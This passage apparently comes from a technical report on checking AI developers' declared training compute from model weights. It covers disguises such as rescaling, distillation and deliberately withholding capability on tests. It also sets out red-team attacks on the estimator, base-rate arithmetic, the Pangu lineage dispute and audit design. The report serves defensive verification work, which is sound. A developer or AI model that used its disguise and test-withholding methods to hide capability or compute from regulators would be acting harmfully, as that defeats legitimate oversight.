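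Some of the other evidence conflicts. For a Chinese version of Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues report a direct weight similarity of 0.01, while *Spectral Signatures* reports 0.93 for what appears to be the same model and method. The two teams may have aligned the weights differently. *FNF* (2026) reports that the similarity measure behind REEF gave high scores to clearly unrelated models, so a high score alone is weak evidence that one model descends from another.

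Suppose the developer says it trained the disputed model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, but the weights turn out to descend from Llama 3.1 70B. The declaration is then false, whatever the four signals indicate, and the total compute behind the weights is at least the amount used to train Llama 3.1 70B. The verifier would still have to establish which model came first, because Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a descendant from a sibling with a common ancestor.

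But a good fingerprint is a poor measure of training length, because it has to stay the same while training continues. In *Spectral Signatures*, the pattern of α across layers settled after about 16,000 steps. At 16 million tokens per step, that is 256 billion tokens, less than 2% of the declared run. The pattern also kept a similarity of 0.98 after random noise as large as the weights was added, although that much noise would almost certainly wreck the model. The individual α values did change, generally rising with the noise. They had fallen during early training, so noise pushes them back towards the values of an untrained network.

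*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler pattern, the spread of the attention weights in each layer. This pattern stayed virtually the same when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's claim that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE descends from Qwen2.5-14B is much disputed, but if it is true, the pattern can persist through 13 trillion tokens of training.

*SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026) found that a model's random starting weights bias its predictions in ways that remain statistically detectable throughout pretraining. This is surprising, since weight decay should nearly erase the starting weights over a long training run. If the bias faded at a known rate, its strength could indicate how long training had lasted, but measuring it would require the starting weights, which only the developer has.

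Continued training is also a poor way to hide compute, because it adds to the total. Another 750 billion tokens would take 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of the real run. This could still have a disproportionate effect on quantization damage, which seems to depend heavily on the learning rate near the end of training.

### Distillation into a fresh model

A developer could keep the 40-trillion-token model unreleased and train a new one, from new random weights, to imitate it. Zhu and colleagues define a model distilled this way as independent of its teacher, so their lineage test wouldn't connect the two.

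If the student also has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, its training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the teacher over the same tokens to produce the predictions the student imitates takes another 2.1 × 10²⁴. Together they add 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the compute of the real run, so this change requires by far the most compute. The developer also loses any ability the student fails to learn.

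The student's quantization damage and spectrum should resemble those of a 15-trillion-token run, because its weights were trained on that many tokens. Its loss and capability should look better than such a run would produce, as DistilBERT's did. The signals would then disagree, but that wouldn't show that the student's declared compute was false. The student would be under the European threshold even with the compute for the teacher's predictions included, because the teacher's own training doesn't count. The teacher would be the undeclared model, and the verifier doesn't have its weights.

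### Withholding capability on tests

The easiest way to lower a capability score is to make the model answer some questions badly. A developer could do this with a little fine-tuning and keep the ability available to its own users. Capability therefore means a model's best performance after a serious effort to elicit it, and an ordinary test score is only a lower bound on that performance.

A verifier with the weights can fine-tune a copy of the model on a few worked examples and see whether the score jumps. If a model that failed hundreds of obscure questions answers them correctly after training on a few dozen unrelated ones, it must have had the knowledge already. The verifier can also look for the same knowledge in ordinary text. If a model gives "Canberra" a high probability after "Parliament House stands in" but answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, it probably has the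 correct answer stored in its weights.

These methods work best when the developer has hidden a lot, but five points on GPQA Diamond is not much more than the test's standard error. A model whose developer hid nothing could easily gain that much from fine-tuning on the format of the questions. The verifier would have to give the reference models the same treatment, use many more questions, and compare the gains.

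The weights provide another check on a model's benchmark scores. *Spectral Signatures* predicts a model's scores from those of the three models whose weights have the most similar spectra. Across 499 open models, its MMLU predictions were off by an average of 1.95 points. A disputed model that scored far below its prediction would deserve a closer look. However, many of these 499 models probably derive from the same base models, which makes prediction easier, and a new frontier model might have no relatives among them. Among versions of Llama 2 13B, the predicted MMLU ranking did not correlate significantly with the real one.

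### Agreement and contradiction

Several of these changes disturb only some of the signals. Rescaling can alter quantization damage and the spectrum but can't change loss or capability. Withholding lowers capability but should leave the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged. Light fine-tuning raises that loss while often improving the skills it targets. Each change takes little compute, so a developer could combine them. The verifier can partly counter rescaling with the standard form, withholding with elicitation, and fine-tuning with brief retraining on ordinary text.

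The verifier has no comparable remedy for choices made during the main run, such as low-precision training or a high final learning rate. These choices can make quantization damage and loss both indicate the same shorter run, and honest developers may make them too.

The table lists the likely effect of each change. "Measured" means someone has observed the effect in a neural network, though the network was often small. "Inferred" means the effect follows from a derivation or from how the change works, and "unknown" means neither kind of evidence is enough to determine the effect.

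| Change | Quantization damage | Weight spectrum | Loss on ordinary text | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Inferred: little or none | Measured: none | Measured: almost none | Inferred: none |
| Rescaling weights | Inferred: can rise or fall a lot | Measured: sizes change, α doesn't under uniform scaling. Inferred: α can change otherwise | Inferred: none | Inferred: none |
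| Light fine-tuning | Measured: fell in SmolLM3 | Measured: top values grow, the rest barely move | Measured: rises with distance moved | Measured: can rise or fall |
| Rounding-tolerant training | Measured: falls | Unknown | Measured: rises | Inferred: falls slightly |
| Pruning | Unknown | Measured: moderate change up to 50%, large at 70% | Measured: rises steeply if heavy and unrepaired | Inferred: falls |
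| Merging | Measured: falls when averaging one run | Measured: moderate change | Inferred: can rise or fall | Inferred: can rise or fall |
| Long continued training | Measured: rises or falls with the recipe | Measured: the pattern across layers mostly persists | Inferred: depends on the new data | Inferred: depends on the new data |
| Distillation into a fresh model | Inferred: matches the student's own run | Inferred: matches the student's own run | Inferred: lower than the student's tokens suggest | Measured: higher than the student's compute suggests |
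| Withholding on tests | Inferred: little change | Inferred: little change | Inferred: little change | Inferred: falls as far as the developer chooses, until elicited |

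## How should a verifier test such an estimator and act on its result?

No one has yet measured much of what determines whether a developer could fool a compute estimator. A regulator could measure it with a red team, a group that attacks a system to show its owner the weaknesses before an opponent exploits them.

### Setting up the attack

The team needs a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Kimpson (2026) gives a clear one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which tests whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal work its operator hasn't declared. In that threat model, the verifier owns the current probe, and the operator controls the software but can't touch the probe. Kimpson also states that no operator in the study tuned its disguise against the detector, so the results don't cover that kind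 of evasion.

In the threat model for the compute estimator, the verifier could assume that the developer wants to pass off a 40-trillion-token run as a 15-trillion-token one, and that it knows the method and the reference models. The verifier should also set a limit on how much capability the developer will give up for the disguise, such as half of the 0.165 units that the hidden tokens added. It should test disguises applied after training separately from those planned from the start, because only a developer who plans ahead can use low-precision training or a high final learning rate.

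The organisers can't train 70-billion-parameter models for this, but they can train pairs of small ones. At the example's ratios of tokens to parameters, a one-billion-parameter model needs 214 billion tokens for the short run and 571 billion for the long one. Thirty such pairs, with varied optimizers, schedules and data, would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of the declared run. A single pair with seven billion parameters would take 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The organisers should still train a few of these larger pairs, since a disguise that works on small models may fail on large ones, and one that fails on small models may work on large ones.

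The red team receives the long-trained model from each pair and tries to make it look like the short-trained one. The organisers use the short-trained models to set the alarm level. They could also hire a second team to train models with unusual but legitimate recipes and see how many set off the alarm.

### Attacking the whole estimator

The team testing the estimator shouldn't include the people who built it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses that had passed their developers' own tests. They needed no new techniques, and they blame the developers' testing methods. Some developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

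"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs an attack designed for it. A standard list of disguises would therefore be a weak test of the estimator, and the verifier has to budget for researchers' time as well as chips.

Most of their advice carries over to compute estimates. They recommend attacking the full defense at once when possible. Here the team would search for weights θ that minimize

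value lost(θ) + c × max(0, estimate(θ) − target)

The second term becomes zero once the estimate falls to the target, and c sets how much weight the team gives to reaching it. This search can find a change that moves several signals together, which a team working on one signal at a time could miss. If the estimator is complicated, the team should check whether one or two parts dominate the result and focus on those.

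The red team also has to minimize a quantity that predicts whether the disguise will succeed. Quantization damage alone doesn't, because the team could remove all of it and still fail if the other signals indicate 40 trillion tokens. Tramèr and colleagues found that several attacks failed for similar reasons and that a better search wouldn't have helped. One alternative they describe is to copy the internal features of a normal example. The red team could take all the readings from an honest short-trained model and adjust the disguised model to bring its readings closer to them, which would also get it past a consistency check.

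Rounding hinders the search for an attack because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives the search no direction to follow. Attackers get around this by computing the direction from a smooth approximation of the rounding, or by using search methods that need only the estimator's output. Tramèr and colleagues start with the simplest attack and add complexity only when it fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

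The main result should be a curve instead of a single success rate:

R(b, v) = lowest estimate reached / true training compute

Here b is the most compute the team could use on the disguise, and v is the most capability it could give up. An undisguised model has an R of about 1. In the example, an R of 0.59 makes the real run look just under the European threshold, and an R of 0.375 makes it look like the declared run. The organisers could report R and the detection rate for budgets of 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the original run's compute. They should also publish the attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, so other researchers couldn't learn how to find one.

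If the verifier trains its estimator on disguised models, the organisers should hold one kind of disguise out of the training set for testing. Kimpson cites two earlier classifiers that detect hidden training from chip measurements. Against a form of light fine-tuning that neither had learned to recognise, detection fell to 43% for one and to between 48% and 88% for the other. After this weakness was found, a second test raised the latter's detection rate to at least 98%.

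### What to publish

A developer with the exact estimator can test its model and stop disguising it once it passes. Keeping the estimator secret would leave the developer unsure whether the model will pass, though Carlini and Wagner's success with substitute detectors suggests that the benefit may be small. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues could examine thirteen defenses because the defenses' developers had released the code or supplied it on request.

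A regulator could publish the method, the reference models and the red team's results, and keep only the random details of each inspection secret until the inspection is over. This secrecy matters because a developer could target details that it can predict. For example, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a program that compares a model's weights with those of possible parents. To save time, the program reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix, which is about 3% of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The positions are the same for every matrix with the same role, layer and size, and anyone can work them out from the public code, so a developer could disturb only those weights. A regulator that holds all the weights can draw new positions, test passages, questions about rare facts and noise for each inspection.

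The developer might then suspect the regulator of choosing a draw that gave the answer it wanted. To rule this out, the regulator can generate the draw from a random number and publish a cryptographic hash of that number before it receives the weights. A hash is a short code computed from data, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. When the regulator later reveals the number, anyone can hash it to check that the regulator didn't change it.

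Randomizing a test's details doesn't protect against a disguise that works for nearly every random draw. The usual attack on a randomized defense optimizes the attacker's average success over many draws. If a developer has trained its model to tolerate rounding on any grid, a randomly chosen grid won't expose it.

Even a bare "pass" or "fail" from the regulator is useful to a developer who can keep resubmitting, because some of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues recommend need only the detector's final decision. The regulator should therefore base its ruling on the first set of weights the developer submits.

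### Keeping the weights

Later tests can detect past evasion only if someone has kept the model's weights. Storage is cheap, but a regulator's archive of private models would be a target for thieves. The developer could instead keep the file and give the regulator a hash, which the regulator could use later to check that the file hadn't changed. The hash wouldn't stop the developer from deleting the file, so the law would have to penalize deletion.

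Saving measurements instead of weights wouldn't be enough, because nobody can run a new kind of test on old measurements. Bin Adil and Aamir's program compresses each model to a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, but they have frozen the sampling settings because any change would silently invalidate every stored fingerprint.

The archived model also has to be the one the developer's customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These could confirm that the weights under evaluation match the ones in use, and would let a regulator run new tests without taking a copy. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

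A rule for reopening cases should protect developers from a regulator that keeps trying new tests on one company until one flags a model. The regulator could require a red-team trial of each new test, apply the test to every archived model, and fix in advance the total false-alarm rate it will accept over a model's lifetime. A flag on a five-year-old model may still be hard to confirm, because the logs may be gone and the engineers may have left, so the archive should include the training records.

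### When the reference models are wrong

So far the verifier's own reference models have been above suspicion. Kimpson's study shows how much can go wrong when they aren't.

Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work on one Nvidia H200 chip, which ran a small language model or sat idle. The detector scores how unusual each five-second stretch looks. Kimpson set the alarm level at the score that 5% of a separate set of 340 stretches of permitted work exceeded. With clean recordings, the detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

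Kimpson then added 18 stretches of training to the 340. That made training just over 5% of the set, so the alarm level rose into the range of scores that training produces. The detection rate for the best-hidden training run, in which training and permitted work shared the chip, fell to zero. The verifier would have had no warning, because raising the alarm level also reduces false alarms. Testing the detector on ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since it still flagged more than 99% of that.

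The same kind of failure can happen without cheating. When Kimpson fitted the detector to only one kind of permitted work but set the alarm level using two, it missed all 188 episodes and again raised no false alarms.

A reference model whose developer understated its token count can corrupt a compute estimator in the same way as undeclared training in the recordings. Suppose the regulator averages four signals with independent errors and sets the alarm level so that 5% of its reference models, all declared at 15 trillion tokens, exceed it. If a tenth of those models really had 40 trillion tokens, detection would fall from 69% to 41%. The false-alarm rate for honest developers would also fall, from 5% to about 1%, so the regulator would probably think its estimator had improved. The understated models do less damage here than the undeclared training did in Kimpson's experiment because the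 signals are noisier and the two groups overlap more.

The developers of the closest reference models in the example, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, reported the token counts themselves. A regulator would be safer using models whose data, logs and checkpoints are public, or models it watched someone train. Kimpson recommends recording permitted work on several days, because a detector fitted to a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The regulator should likewise use reference models from several developers.

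The verifier should also test the estimator regularly on models it knows to be over the limit. These controls have to be close to the alarm level, because an estimator that flags a model trained on ten times the declared number of tokens may still miss one trained on 2.7 times the declared number.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good test can produce many wrong accusations if most developers are honest. Suppose 5% of developers cheat, and the estimator flags 60% of cheats and 2% of honest developers. Out of 1,000 developers, 50 cheat, and the estimator flags 30 of them. It also flags 19 of the 950 honest ones. The probability that a flagged developer cheated is therefore 30/49, or 61%.

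If the cheats disguise their models and detection drops to 10%, the estimator flags only five of the 50, along with the same 19 honest developers. A flagged developer then has a 21% chance of being guilty, while a clean result lowers that chance only from 5% to 4.6%.

The table adds a middle case, a detection rate of 22%. Averaging the four signals would achieve this against an undisguised 40-trillion-token run if their errors had a correlation of 0.6 and the false-alarm rate were 2%. If the errors were independent, the detection rate would be 53%, so the 60% in the first row is already optimistic.

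| Detection rate | Chance that a flagged developer cheated | Chance that a cleared developer cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 2.1% |
| 22% | 37% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 21% | 4.6% |

These results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, the regulator would have to test 149 independent, honestly reported models without flagging any. If the true rate were 10%, a flag would mean only a 24% chance of guilt, even if the test caught 60% of violations.

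It is often easier to work with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate / false-alarm rate

Before the test, the odds that the developer is cheating are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 30, or by 5 if the developer has disguised the model. Suppose the regulator then makes a separate check that cheats fail ten times as often as honest developers do. Failing it would raise the chance of guilt from 61% to 94%, or from 21% to 72% with the disguise. These figures hold only if the second check doesn't share the first one's errors, so checking records is a better second check than measuring the same weights again.

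### The Pangu dispute

A 2025 dispute shows the risk of publishing a weight statistic without a reliable false-alarm rate. The dispute was about whether one model was derived from another, not about training compute, but it involved the same kind of evidence.

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which claimed that Huawei had built the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that is, converting the finished dense model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

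For each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gives four curves per model that show how the spread changes with depth. They rescaled each curve to mean zero and variance one, then measured the correlation between the two models' curves. The correlation was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. They reported an average of 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

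Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

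zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers had also found a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's code. This is weaker evidence of copied weights than it sounds, because a company can reuse another developer's code without reusing its weights. Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quotes the lab as saying that it had used parts of other developers' open-source code and marked the copyright as the licences require.

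The statistic is harder to dismiss, but a correlation of 0.927 doesn't mean a 92.7% chance of copying. Yoon and colleagues report p-values, which usually give the chance of a correlation at least that high if the true one were zero. Unrelated models correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, so zero is the wrong baseline. Twelve models also make only 66 pairs, so even if none of the other 65 had come close to 0.927, the true false-alarm rate at that level could have been as high as 4.5%. In fact, some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

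*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the statistic on 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it identified 75% of the related pairs. It identified eight of the ten upcycled models but only three of the ten that had gone through long further training. Huawei's model would have gone through both. Zeng and colleagues warn that such measures "may carry a risk of false positives". They were promoting a rival method, which scored perfectly on the same pairs, but their test of the statistic is still much better evidence than the original twelve models.

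Comparing a model with more candidates raises the risk of a false match. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, a model compared with 11 others has a 10% chance of at least one. Against the 37 models in Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database, the chance would be 31%.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their program partly in response to this dispute, and they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy. The program combines four weight signals into a probability. It reports a match only at 90% or above and calls anything between 50% and 90% inconclusive. If it can't measure a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, which makes an accusation less likely. In a test with 13 true parent-child pairs and 107 false ones, it identified all the true pairs and reported no false matches, though the actual false-match rate could still be nearly 3%. A compute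 regulator could copy the program's inconclusive range and its practice of showing every score next to those of unrelated models.

Reportedly, no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute between Huawei and Alibaba. But both companies' weights were public and the statistic is simple, so the problem was probably the lack of a referee both sides accepted.

### After a flag

Huawei's early checkpoints would have been better evidence than any correlation, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while an upcycled one starts with its parent's. A flag from a compute estimator should likewise lead to a request for records, not directly to a fine. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a legitimate reason for departing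 from its declaration.

The regulator could first ask the developer for an innocent explanation. If the developer says that an unusual optimizer increased the quantization damage, the regulator can train a few small models with and without that optimizer and check whether the damage changes as claimed.

The regulator could then ask for the checkpoints, training logs, data and chip records. If the developer saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints of the declared run, each interval would cover 150 billion tokens. The regulator could train from one checkpoint on the declared data for that interval and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. That takes 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or less than three hours on the 16,384-chip cluster that would need 11 days for the whole declared run. The developer would also have to save the optimizer's internal state. With Adam, each checkpoint would then take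 up about 840 gigabytes, and the full set about 84 terabytes.

A developer who relabelled the checkpoints of the 40-trillion-token run would fail a check of any interval, because each one would contain 2.7 times as much training as declared. Another developer might put all the hidden training into one interval and report the other 99 accurately. One random check would then have a 1% chance of finding it, so the regulator should also check the intervals in which the weights or the loss changed most.

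Retraining needs a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's data and code. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to arrange between rival states. They are more optimistic about interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have a long history in other fields and don't depend on the weights. A domestic regulator has an easier task, since it can require developers to keep checkpoints and penalize those who don't.

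The regulator should also audit some developers whose models pass. It can work out how many with a simple inspection game, in which a developer decides whether to cheat and the regulator decides whom to audit. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the largest fine under the AI Act is €300 million. If hiding the extra compute is worth €50 million, cheating is no longer profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six. If an audit always uncovers the truth, a regulator without an estimator would have to audit 17% of all models at random.

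If the estimator flags 60% of cheats, auditing only the flagged models would be enough, and 2% of honest developers would face an audit. If disguises cut detection to 10%, the regulator would also have to audit about 7% of the models that pass, raising the share of honest developers audited to about 9%. Even then, the estimator could cut the number of audits nearly in half. The reduction is smaller if audits uncover only half of all violations, in which case the regulator has to audit 27% of honest developers with the estimator and 33% without it.

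Random audits would also show how many cheats the estimator misses, which the regulator can't learn from the flagged models alone.
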